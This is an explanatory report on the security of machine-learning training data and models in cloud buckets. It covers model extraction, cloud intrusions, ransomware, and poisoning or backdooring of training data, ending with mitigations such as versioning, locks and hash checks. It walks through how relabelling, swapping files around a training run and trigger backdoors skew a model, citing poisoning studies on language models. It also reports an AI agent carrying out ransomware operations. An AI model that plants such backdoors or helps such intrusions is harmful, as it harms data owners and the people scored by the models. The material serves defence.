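Someone who cannot read the bucket may still be able to imitate the model by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on its answers. Researchers call this model extraction. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the formal study of the problem to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries is enough to closely copy linear models, decision trees and small neural networks.

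A model like the lender's could be among the easy cases. Suppose it is a logistic regression on three inputs and returns an exact probability of approval, *p*. Then

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debts + *w*₃ × sum requested + *b*

The three weights and the constant *b* are unknown, and each answer gives one equation, so four suitably varied requests reveal the whole model. If the lender rounded the probabilities, the result would be less exact. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", an imitator needs many more requests to find where the decision changes.

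Large language models are much harder to recover in this way. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying what a model does from recovering its internal parts. It cites Model Leeching as an example of copying behaviour, an attack that trains a small local model on ChatGPT's answers to one task. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who closely copied text classifiers built on the language model BERT, and by Xu and colleagues, whose substitute outperformed the original on some benchmarks. Such a substitute is valuable to a competitor, but it is a different model with its own mistakes.

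Researchers have had less success recovering the weights themselves through queries. Carlini and colleagues (2024) extracted one complete layer of production language models this way, the final one, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next word or word fragment. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 and an internal width of 8,192, that layer would hold about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total, while copying the model file from a bucket yields all 70 billion.

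Imitating a model also leaves more traces than copying it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that imitators have to send many requests, so although each one looks plausible, the model's owner can search for the pattern across a period of traffic. Copying an artifact takes a handful of requests to S3, which the owner can see only if the bucket logs reads.

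A copied model is useful even to someone who doesn't want to run a competing service, because they can test inputs on it. Hawkins lists fraud detection and malware classification among the uses where knowing the model helps an attacker design inputs that get past it. An applicant with the lender's model could try 10,000 versions of an application, changing the stated debts and the sum requested until the model recommends approval. The lender would see only the version submitted. Someone who has only an imitation of the model can do something similar. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* reports that Papernot and colleagues used a substitute model in 2017 to design inputs that misled the original. Inputs designed this way may fail on the real model, but an applicant with an exact copy knows the result in advance until the lender retrains the model.

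### Which services put the weights in the customer's bucket

Whether a bucket contains a model depends on the service that trained it. An ordinary SageMaker training job, like the lender's, leaves the finished model in the customer's bucket. After a fine-tuning job, Bedrock puts training metrics, and sometimes validation metrics, in the customer's bucket but keeps the model in storage that AWS manages, as AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* explains.

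Both cases have exceptions. When customers fine-tune Nova, Amazon's own family of models, on SageMaker, the resulting checkpoints go to a bucket managed by the service, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*. Bedrock's import feature starts from weights in the customer's own bucket, where they can still be copied after the import unless the customer deletes them.

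| Job | Where the weights are | What someone who can read the customer's bucket can copy |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker training job | The customer's bucket | The model, any checkpoints and the training data |
| Fine-tuning Nova on SageMaker | A bucket managed by AWS | The training data |
| Fine-tuning on Bedrock | Storage managed by AWS | The training data and the metrics |
| Importing a model into Bedrock | The customer's bucket, then Bedrock as well | The model |

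Tenable's percentages for AI training buckets concern Bedrock, so they mostly describe exposed training data rather than exposed models. The lender trains with an ordinary SageMaker job, so read access would expose both its training data and its model.

Keeping the weights in the provider's storage prevents a badly written bucket policy from exposing them, but the customer then depends on the provider's own permissions. On Vertex AI, those permissions let one deployed model read all the others until Google fixed the problem.

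### Rebuilding a model from its training data

When a service withholds the weights, a thief with the training data can try to repeat the training. An example Bedrock fine-tuning job from AWS needs little more than the name of the base model, the location of one data file and three settings: the number of passes over the data (epochs), the number of examples per step (batch size) and the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. Other AWS customers can use the same base model, so someone who copied the data file could run a similar job from their own account.

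The metrics that Bedrock leaves in the customer's bucket help a thief work out the training settings. The training file has one row per step, with the step number, the epoch and the training loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the training examples. Suppose the lender fine-tuned a language model on its 100,000 past decisions and the file shows 12,500 steps in each epoch. Dividing the number of decisions by the number of steps gives a batch size of eight. The learning rate isn't in the file, but a thief could estimate it by running short trials with different values and comparing the loss at each step with the lender's.

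A replica trained on the copied data would still differ from the original. Training programs usually shuffle the examples at random, and small differences early on carry through to the final weights. The two models should behave alike on most inputs and disagree on some borderline ones. This might not matter to a competitor, but someone planning to trick the original model would find the replica less reliable than an exact copy.

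The data's value to a thief depends on how much of the model's cost went into collecting and labelling it. The lender's own model, trained on 100,000 short rows, would take minutes to retrain on a laptop. The lender spent its money on collecting the decisions and paying staff to check the doubtful labels, and the results of all that work are in `data`. A thief who copies `data` and the scripts in `code` effectively has the model. For a large language model trained from scratch, a thief who has the data would still have to pay for the computing.

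Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. According to AWS, Bedrock writes sample prompts from the generated training set to the customer's bucket, along with a report on which prompts it accepted and rejected. Anyone who can read the bucket can see some of the small model's training data, though perhaps not all of it.

### Personal data and passwords

The lender's loan records reveal the incomes and debts of past applicants, which a thief can exploit without the model. Copied weights can leak personal data too. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can reproduce some of their training data in their answers. AWS advises customers to filter out confidential data before training and, if they forget, to delete the model and train a new one.

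*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have extracted training data, including personal information, from language models in public use. Larger models memorise more, and so do models that see the same passage repeatedly. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't fully protect the training data, but a thief who has the weights can query the model without limits or monitoring.

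Training files also contain passwords and access keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials, scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

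The scan shows how easily credentials get into training data unnoticed. It doesn't measure how many buckets are exposed by mistake, because people had published these datasets on purpose. Private training buckets may well contain more credentials, since their owners have had no reason to clean the files for publication.

Some of the credentials were for other people's buckets. Ayrey found 3,343 working AWS keys, of which 907 could list the account's S3 buckets. The buckets they exposed held at least 185 terabytes, including 51.7 terabytes in buckets set to block public access, a setting that doesn't stop someone with a leaked key. The team checked only sizes and settings and never listed or opened a file, so the scan doesn't establish that the keys could read the files.

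Many of the other finds were trivial. The typical database in MongoDB, a common online database system, held only 2.8 megabytes, and many had names such as `test`. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. That would be about 300 million people with 1.3 kilobytes each, enough for a name, an address and a few other details, so the estimate is at least plausible. Ayrey left the details for a later article.

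One of the leaked AWS keys was tied to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a published collection of a million chatbot conversations. Ayrey found about 18 copies of the key. It could have ended up in someone else's training data even if the company had kept all its buckets closed.

### From a readable file to administrator access

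A credential in a readable file can turn read access into write access. On 28 November 2025 the cloud security company Sysdig observed an intrusion that worked this way. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the attack on an unnamed AWS customer in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

The customer had public S3 buckets containing working AWS keys and material for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the user's question. The buckets' names followed the conventions of common AI tools, and the attacker had been searching for such names.

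The keys belonged to a user who could read widely across the account and also change the code of Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. Brucato and Clark think the customer had created this user to automate tasks in Bedrock. The attacker first tried to take on roles with names like `sysadmin`, but AWS refused. The attacker then replaced the code of an existing function that ran under an execution role with administrator rights. The new code used those rights to create access keys for an administrator.

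The attack took three versions of the code because the first targeted a user without the administrator rights its name suggested. The successful run came eight minutes after the keys were stolen.

The attacker needed more than read access to the buckets. Someone had left keys in a public file, the user they belonged to could rewrite code, and the function had far more rights than an ordinary task needs. Removing any one of the three would have blocked this route. The lender should therefore judge its buckets partly by the credentials inside them, since a file that looks harmless in a list of permissions may give access to the rest of the account.

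With administrator access, the attacker copied stored passwords, program code and internal data from S3 buckets, and later used the victim's buckets to store scripts. The attacker also ran language models at the victim's expense and started an expensive machine of the kind used for training, but shut it down after five minutes. Sysdig infers that the attacker had help from a language model, based on the style of the attacker's code and a link in it to a software repository that doesn't exist.

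Early on, the attacker listed the account's custom Bedrock models and its SageMaker models and training jobs. Brucato and Clark don't report that the attacker copied any of them, and IBM, Unit 42 and Truffle don't report a criminal taking a model from a misconfigured bucket. Hawkins's team worked with its clients' consent, and Unit 42 copied models from its own test project. In Microsoft's leak, the models the employee meant to share were free to download anyway.

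These accounts include no confirmed case, but that is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. A theft leaves the original file in place, so the owner won't notice it unless someone checks the logs. A company that does find out may have no duty to announce it if no personal data was involved.

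## What write access does to a dataset: deletion and alteration

The lender's shared role can write to every file it can read. S3 has no action for editing part of a file, so someone who wants to change one label downloads the file, edits the copy and uploads it under the same name. This takes both read and write permission, which an ordinary training job has. Adding a file, or replacing one without reading it, takes only write permission.

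Tenable's *Runtime Data Manipulation*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, describes altering the S3 training data for a Bedrock custom model as a possible attack path. It does not report an incident.

### Changes a writer can make

Suppose the lender's cleaning job saves its 100,000 rows as ten files under `data/train`. Of these rows, 60,000 are approvals, a rate of 60%. The district with 2,000 rows has 1,200 approvals, so its approval rate is also 60%.

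The easiest change is to add a file. A SageMaker job can take its input as a prefix, and AWS's *S3DataSource* specifies that SageMaker then trains on every file whose name starts with that prefix. A new file with a matching name becomes training data at the next run without anyone editing the job. Files can also be included by accident, because `data/train` matches files in `data/train-old/`. Ending the prefix with a slash prevents this, but it doesn't keep out a file that someone deliberately puts in the right folder.

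Someone with write access can also change existing rows. They could turn approvals into refusals, but changes to the other columns matter as much. If they raised the recorded incomes of refused applicants from the district, every label would still match the lender's real decision, so staff who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong.

Finally, someone with write access can remove rows selectively, for example some of the approvals from one district. The table compares three ways of tampering with 600 rows.

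| Change | Rows in the dataset | Rows from the district | Approval rate in the district | Approval rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Relabel 600 of the district's approvals as refusals | 100,000 | 2,000 | 30% | 59.4% |
| Delete 600 of the district's approvals | 99,400 | 1,400 | 42.9% | 59.8% |
| Add 600 invented refusals from the district | 100,600 | 2,600 | 46.2% | 59.6% |

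Relabelling shifts the district's rate most because each altered row removes an approval and adds a refusal. It also leaves the number of rows unchanged. None of the three changes moves the overall approval rate by more than 0.6 percentage points, so a check of the totals would probably miss all of them. A check by district would catch them, but only if somebody thinks to run it, and someone with write access can pick a group that nobody tracks.

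### Editing the file list or the validation set

A SageMaker training job can take a manifest, which lists the files to use, instead of a prefix. This stops SageMaker from picking up files added to the folder, but the manifest is also a file in S3. Anyone who can edit it can drop a file from the training run without changing the bucket's copy. Someone who opened the folder would still see every file and might assume the model had learned from them all.

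All the files in one manifest must come from the same bucket. According to AWS, the job's role must also be able to read each of them. The lender's role can read only `lender-ml`, so a writer could not point the manifest at a bucket of their own. The old SageMaker quick-setup role had no such limit and could have read from an outsider's bucket in the same region if that bucket's policy allowed it.

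SageMaker also accepts an augmented manifest, which contains training data as well as file locations. For an image collection, this file may hold the labels, so editing it could change the labels of the whole collection without changing any images.

The validation set is the part of the data that a team keeps out of training and uses to score the model. Suppose the lender sets aside 10,000 rows, of which 200 come from the district and 120 of those are approvals. If altered training data has produced a model that refuses everyone from the district, the model gets those 120 wrong. That lowers the overall score by at most 1.2 percentage points, which the lender might put down to chance. If whoever altered the training data also changes the 120 labels to refusals, the model is marked correct on all 200 rows, and even a separate score for the district looks perfect.

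The writer may not need this extra step. If the lender splits its data into training and validation rows after the tampering, altered rows end up in both sets.

### The gap between checking the data and training on it

The lender's staff might check the doubtful labels on Monday and start the training job on Friday. The job reads whatever is in the bucket on Friday, including any changes made since the check. If the lender retrains every month from the same files, the time since the last check grows with each run unless someone checks the labels again.

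*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how public image collections can change after they are published. Such a collection is often only a list of web addresses and captions, because the maintainers cannot store or lawfully redistribute the images. Everyone who trains on it downloads the images again, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data. It estimates that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset.

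The same paper describes a second attack that needs only a few minutes of access. Wikipedia's regular snapshots copy articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when a snapshot will reach a given page and edit the page just before. Moderators undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the altered text.

A scheduled training job gives someone with write access a similar opportunity. Suppose the lender's job starts at 2 a.m. on the first of each month and first copies the data to its own disk. Someone could replace a file at 1:50 a.m. and restore the original at 3 a.m. Anyone who inspected the bucket that morning would find the original file, even though the model had been trained on the replacement. The only reliable check is therefore one the job runs on its own copy, after the download and before training.

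### How much of the data an attacker controls

Poisoning research usually assumes an attacker with much less power than this. In the image collections that Carlini and colleagues examined, the attacker can change some images but cannot edit captions or add or remove list entries. The lender's role allows all of these changes.

Studies of data poisoning in language models have mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains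 a chosen trigger. In this case, the intended behaviour was to produce gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data hardly mattered.

This makes poisoning look easier for outsiders who can contribute only a little text. But the experiments used language models and a trigger phrase, and a model trained on a table of incomes and debts may respond quite differently. They therefore don't show that altering 250 rows, 0.25% of the lender's data, would corrupt the loan model.

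The attacker in these experiments can't change the rest of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text. Someone with write access to the whole bucket can alter 250 rows or all 100,000, so they decide whether any clean data remains. The main reason to alter only a few rows is to avoid being noticed.

Carlini and colleagues noted that hundreds of papers simply assume an attacker can modify the training data, and that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Outsiders cannot reach private data such as the lender's by buying domain names, but an over-permissive policy is one way they can gain the access needed to modify it.

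### Deletion that stops the job, and deletion that doesn't

If somebody deletes everything under `data/train`, the next training job fails because it has nothing to read, and the lender finds out that day. The damage may be severe, but the failed job produces no model to deploy.

Partial deletion is harder to notice. If one of the ten files disappears, a job that reads the prefix trains on the remaining 90,000 rows and finishes normally. The effect on the model depends on how the lender divided its rows among the files. If it shuffled them first, losing a file would at most reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. If it kept one file per district, losing a small file would remove all 2,000 rows from one district, and the model would score applicants from there using patterns learned from other districts.

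A manifest helps here because it names each file. When the job requests one that is missing, S3 returns an error, whereas a job that reads a prefix can't detect that there used to be ten files.

### The Codefinger ransom campaign

In January 2025 Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, published *Abusing AWS Native Services*, a description of an attacker it calls Codefinger, who made S3 data unreadable without deleting it. Halcyon had identified two victims in the preceding weeks, neither of them its customers.

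The attack relied on a legitimate S3 feature, server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C). The customer sends an encryption key with each request, and S3 uses it to encrypt or decrypt the file, then discards it. Codefinger used leaked or published AWS credentials to encrypt the victims' files with a key that only the attacker had. AWS's activity log records a fingerprint of the key, but the key can't be recovered from it. The attacker then set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note in each folder.

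AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes the same pattern without naming Codefinger. Attackers with valid credentials were sending large numbers of copy requests that overwrote files with newly encrypted versions.

Halcyon says the encryption uses permissions to read and write files, so even a role with only the S3 actions that AWS recommends for training could encrypt any file it can reach. Setting a seven-day deadline also requires permission to change the bucket's lifecycle rules, which tell S3 when to delete files automatically. The lender's role has this permission too.

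The campaign was not specific to AI. Neither Halcyon nor AWS mentions training data or models, and the technique works on any kind of file. Halcyon called the data unrecoverable without the attacker's key, but *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), an alert from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), makes an exception for victims who had versioning turned on and could restore earlier copies.

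### What AWS has changed since

AWS first responded with automatic countermeasures, which it says stopped "a high percentage" of attempts, though it gives no figure. It also acknowledged that it can't reliably distinguish an attacker with valid credentials from the customer. It advised customers who didn't use SSE-C to block it with a policy and to replace permanent access keys with short-lived ones.

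In November 2025 AWS announced that S3 would disable SSE-C by default. The change began on 6 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), which doesn't mention ransomware. S3 now disables SSE-C on every new bucket, and has disabled it for new uploads to existing buckets in accounts that held no files encrypted this way.

According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, new buckets in the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions don't get the new default. AWS also left all existing buckets unchanged in any account where at least one bucket contained SSE-C files, to avoid breaking the applications that used them. It would therefore have left unchanged the existing buckets of an earlier victim who still had files encrypted under an attacker's key.

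Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can reverse the default and turn SSE-C back on. The lender's `s3:*` includes that permission, so an intruder with the lender's role would need one more request than before. An organisation-wide policy gives stronger protection because the role cannot edit it.

### Ransomware aimed at AI files

In July 2026 Sysdig reported ransomware written specifically for machine-learning systems. Sysdig attributes it to an attacker it calls JadePuffer, and believes an AI agent carries out the attacker's operations. According to Sysdig, the ransomware looks for about 180 file types, including model checkpoints and training datasets. The attacker got in by exploiting a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications.

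Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agent collected cloud keys and database passwords on the machine and used them to reach internal databases. Its first attempt to deploy the ransomware failed and the second succeeded. The article reports no loss of training data. It quotes an estimate by Sysdig's Michael Clark that rebuilding a model costs between $75,000 and $500,000, but does not explain how he arrived at that range.

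This program works on a computer's files, whereas Codefinger used S3's encryption. If the program attacked a notebook holding a copy of the lender's data, the lender could download the data from the bucket again. If the notebook also held cloud keys, the bucket would be at risk too. Clark recommends keeping offline copies of finished models, and the same reasoning applies to data that took years to collect.

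### Versioning, and what a delete then does

With versioning turned on, S3 keeps the old version of a file whenever somebody uploads a new one under the same name. If someone with write access changes 600 labels in `train-02.csv`, the correct file is still there as an older version. Versioning cannot bring back files that somebody overwrote before the owner turned it on.

AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes two kinds of deletion. An ordinary delete request names only the file. S3 keeps the data but adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the current version, and reports that the file doesn't exist. If the request also names a version ID, S3 permanently removes that version, and AWS cannot recover it.

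Each kind of request needs its own permission, so an owner can let a job delete files without letting it erase their older versions. Lifecycle rules are a way around this, because a rule can make S3 delete all older versions after a set number of days, and S3 carries out the deletion itself. Someone who can change the lifecycle rules can therefore erase old versions without having either delete permission.

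Removing the delete marker undoes an ordinary delete. AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains that the marker has its own version ID, so removing it requires permission to delete specific versions. The same permission lets a person permanently delete the file's earlier versions. Copying the old version back under the file's usual name avoids this, because it requires only permission to read old versions and to write.

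Versioning doesn't stop a job from training on altered data, because the job reads the current version. AWS also charges for every version it stores. The charge hardly matters for the lender's 20 megabytes, but a team that rewrote a one-terabyte image collection every night would accumulate about 30 terabytes of old versions in a month, and would soon want a lifecycle rule to delete them.

How long to keep old versions depends on how soon the team would notice a problem. Ransomware is usually obvious quickly, but altered labels may go unnoticed until applicants complain about a model that has been running for months. If the lender deletes old versions after 30 days and finds the tampering 40 days after it happened, no clean version is left.

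### Retention locks

Object Lock, an S3 feature that requires versioning, prevents anyone from deleting a particular version of a file until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

| Mode | Who can delete a locked version early |
|---|---|
| Governance | Anyone with the permission `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` |
| Compliance | Nobody, including the account's root user, short of closing the whole account |

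Governance mode would not restrict the lender's shared role, because `s3:*` includes the bypass permission. The AWS web console sends the bypass instruction by default, so a person with that permission could delete a locked version without realising it was locked. Compliance mode would restrict the role, but it would also prevent the lender from erasing an applicant's record from a locked file before the lock expired, even if the applicant had a legal right to erasure.

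A lock protects only the version it is applied to. Anyone with write permission can still upload a newer version under the same name or add a delete marker. The correct loan records would remain intact in the locked version, but the training job would read the altered ones.

The lender could avoid this if its job specified a version. However, the input settings that AWS documents for SageMaker take a prefix or a list of file names and have no field for a version ID. The lender would have to write its training script to fetch the chosen versions, or save each release of the dataset under a new name.

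Choosing the end date for a lock is also difficult, because the lender can't know in advance how long it will use a model. AWS added a feature in September 2026 that addresses this (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). An owner can place a hold on a file together with a duration. S3 protects the file while the hold is on, and the duration starts only when somebody releases the hold. The lender could hold a dataset while any model trained on it was in use, then keep it locked for another year.

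AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* proposes using the same feature against ransomware, with a duration of 30 days. To delete a protected version, an intruder must first release the hold and then, in compliance mode, wait 30 days. The post recommends allowing different identities to release the hold and delete the version, so that no single stolen credential can do both.

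The post also warns that an upload can override a bucket's default lock by specifying its own lock settings, so the owner needs a policy that refuses uploads with weaker settings. S3 applies the default only to new versions, so the owner has to lock existing files separately.

### Copies in a separate account

A copy in another bucket of the same account may not survive an intruder with broad rights. In January 2025 AWS recommended keeping a second copy of critical data in a different bucket, and perhaps in a different account or region. An intruder who controlled the lender's role could delete everything in `lender-ml`, but could not touch a copy in another account unless that account had given the role access. A copy in another account would also survive the closing of the lender's account, the only event that a compliance lock does not protect against.

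S3 can make these copies automatically. Replication helps after a deletion or an attack like Codefinger's, but it also carries over alterations. If someone with write access changes 600 labels in the original, the altered file soon arrives in the second account as the current version. According to AWS, its fastest replication service copies 99.99% of files within 15 minutes, so the lender would have very little time to stop the altered file from being copied. It would have to restore an older version from the second account, which means versioning and locks matter there as well.

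### Checking file hashes when the job loads the data

Versions and copies help the lender recover, but they don't alert it to a problem. The lender can detect one by checking its files against a list of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Changing a label from 1 to 0 therefore changes the file's hash, even though its size and number of rows stay the same.

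After checking the labels, the lender's staff calculate a hash for each file and save the list. The training job later copies the files to its own disk, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the saved list. The example below uses four invented files and hashes, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| File | Hash in the list | Hash when the job loads the data | What happened | What the lender does |
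|---|---|---|---|---|
| `train-01.csv` | 9c41 | 9c41 | Nothing | Uses the file |
| `train-02.csv` | 5e07 | b3d8 | Someone changed the contents | Restores the earlier version |
| `train-03.csv` | 71fa | No file | Someone deleted it | Restores the old version or fetches the copy from the second account |
| `train-04.csv` | Not listed | 2a96 | Someone added it | Removes it and finds out who uploaded it |

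The job should stop if any line fails. It also has to compare the list and the folder in both directions. Checking only the listed files would miss `train-04.csv`, and checking only the files in the folder would miss that `train-03.csv` is gone. The list should also include the validation files and the manifest, since otherwise someone with write access could alter them freely.

The check takes little time for most datasets. A program that hashes 500 megabytes per second would finish the lender's loan records in 0.04 seconds and a one-terabyte collection in about 33 minutes. Several processors hashing different files at once would be faster.

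Carlini and colleagues proposed this defence for public image collections and added support for the checks to the most popular download tool. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets in their study adopted the checks. They noted that the checks also reject good images when a website resizes or recompresses them, because the files then have new hashes. A private dataset has less of this trouble because the lender controls when its files change, but the lender has to make a new list each time the cleaning job runs.

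### When a hash list fails

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If someone with write access alters the labels before staff calculate the hashes, the altered labels will pass every later hash check. The lender should calculate and record the hashes as soon as staff have checked the data, using the same copy they checked. Even then, the hashes cannot detect wrong labels that an employee entered before the check and colleagues missed.

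The list's location matters just as much, because if the lender saved it under `data`, an intruder with the shared role could replace both a training file and its line in the list. Keeping the list in another account, where the training job can read it but not change it, prevents this. The lender could also calculate one hash for the whole list and have an engineer enter it in the settings each time she starts a job. An intruder who changed the list would then have to change the job's settings as well.

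The shared role can also rewrite the program that compares the hashes, because the lender keeps its scripts in `code`. An intruder could delete the comparison without changing the list.

### Finding the models that need retraining

Restoring the right file doesn't repair a model already trained on the wrong one. To identify the affected models, the lender needs a record of the exact data each training job loaded. The hash of the list is enough if the lender keeps every old list. Version IDs would also work if the script fetched particular versions.

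Suppose the lender trained models on 1 March, 1 June and 1 September, and discovers in October that somebody altered `train-02.csv` on 10 May and restored it on 20 July. The records for March and September show the correct hash, and the record for June shows the hash of the altered file. The lender has to retrain only the June model, unless it built the September model by continuing from June's weights. In that case, the September model may have inherited what the June model learned from the altered file. A record should therefore also name the model from which a job started.

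If the job had stopped on a wrong hash, it would not have produced the June model. The record is still useful if the lender added the check later, or if the list contained the altered file's hash.

Without such records, the lender would have to compare the dates of the old file versions with the start times of its jobs, which requires a complete version history. If a lifecycle rule had already deleted the old versions, the lender could not tell which of the three models were trained on the altered file, and it would be safest to retrain all three.

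## How altered training data skews a model's outputs

By October the lender has restored the correct `train-02.csv`, but it trained its June model on the altered file, so the model's recommendations still reflect the altered data. How wrong they are depends on how training uses each row.

### Training follows the average

Training searches for the weights that give the lowest average error over the whole dataset. In symbols, it looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

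(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of rows, and Σ sums over them. For each row, *xᵢ* is the application, *yᵢ* the label and *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*) the model's prediction. The loss *L* grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, use much the same formula for a poisoned training run, adding the attacker's examples to the sum alongside the clean ones. The formula has no term for whether a label is true, so a false label counts as much as any other.

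Suppose the lender's model can give only one approval probability, *p*, to everybody from the district, and that a share *a* of the district's rows are approvals. With log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no decisions, the average loss on those rows is

−*a* × log(*p*) − (1 − *a*) × log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *a*, so the model ends up predicting whatever share of approvals the data contains.

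### Six hundred labels in one district

The earlier example gave the district the same 60% approval rate as everywhere else. Suppose instead that 1,400 of its 2,000 rows, or 70%, are approvals. Someone then relabels 600 of those approvals as refusals, which changes 0.6% of the dataset. That leaves 800 approvals, or 40%, and the model's predicted probability of approval for the district falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A lender that approves applicants when the probability is above 0.5 would go from approving everyone in the district to refusing everyone.

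So few rows can do this because the other 98,000 concern other districts. Lowering *p* from 0.7 to 0.4 cuts the average loss on the district's altered rows from 0.87 to 0.67 without raising the loss on other rows, however large the rest of the dataset is. If the lender removed the district column, the model could not treat these applicants separately, and the false refusals would slightly lower the chances of everyone with similar incomes and debts.

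The lender tests the model on another 10,000 decisions with the same mix, so 200 come from the district and 140 of those are approvals.

| Model and test set | Correct answers in the district | Accuracy in the district | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, clean test set | 140 of 200 | 70% | None |
| Skewed model, clean test set | 60 of 200 | 30% | Down 0.8 points |
| Skewed model, test set altered in the same way | 120 of 200 | 60% | Down 0.2 points |

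In the last row, somebody has also relabelled 60 of the 140 approvals in the test set as refusals. The skewed model still refuses all 200 applicants, but 120 of those refusals now match the labels.

If the model is right about 80% of the time, its score on 10,000 random decisions typically varies by about 0.4 points by chance, so a fall of 0.8 points might prompt a second look, but a fall of 0.2 would not. Scoring the district separately is a much better test. With 200 rows, that score typically varies by about 3 points, so a fall of 40 points is too large to be chance, and even the 10-point fall on the altered test set should prompt a closer look.

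A model that also weighs income and debts would still approve some applicants from the district, which makes the bias harder to spot from individual cases. If the 600 relabelled rows were chosen at random from the 1,400 approvals, four in seven approvals kept their label, so each applicant's chance of approval in the data falls to four-sevenths of what it was. A model that learned these proportions exactly and approved anyone with a chance above 50% would approve only people whose original chance was above 87.5%. Someone with an original chance of 80% would drop to 46% and be refused.

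### General degradation, bias and backdoors

Relabelling one district's approvals as denials biases a model against a chosen group. An attacker may instead want the model to make more mistakes of every kind, or may want to plant a backdoor that does nothing until a trigger appears in the input.

Degrading a model's overall performance can be hard. If somebody flipped 10% of all the lender's labels at random, a group with a 70% approval rate would drop only to 66%, and a model that follows the majority would make the same decisions as before. Zhao and Lao found that simple relabelling also did little to neural networks that sort images into many classes. To do serious damage, they also had to strengthen the features of the true class in the images before attaching a false label.

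They then pursued narrower aims. One was to make a network put nearly every image into a single class, such as a military classifier that reports birds and planes as missiles. Another was to ruin accuracy on one class while preserving it on the others, so that the classifier would miss missiles but still recognise everything else. This was harder because poisoned images from one class also reduced accuracy on the others, so they had to add correctly labelled images from those classes.

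The classes in these experiments are kinds of objects, not groups of people, so the experiments don't measure discrimination. The lender's model is probably easier for an attacker to skew, because it reads the district directly from a column and has only two possible answers.

Altered training data can bias a language model's answers about a particular subject. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack called virtual prompt injection, in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%.

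To plant a backdoor, somebody could add 100 invented applications to the lender's data, each for exactly 17,431 and marked as approved despite a tiny income. If no genuine applicant has ever asked for that sum, no genuine row contradicts the pattern, and the model can learn it without changing any other decision. An accomplice who later applies for 17,431 gets a recommendation to approve. A logistic regression couldn't learn this, because it has a single weight for the sum requested, but a decision tree or a neural network could. Testing by district wouldn't reveal the backdoor, nor would any other test without an application for that sum.

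### Counting poisoned documents

The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents belongs to this last kind. They measured its success by comparing a model's output with and without the trigger on perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. They treated a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

Gibberish is a crude effect, so they also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step. They suspect that the model has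 to update its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times, and that a step counts as one update however many poisoned examples it contains.

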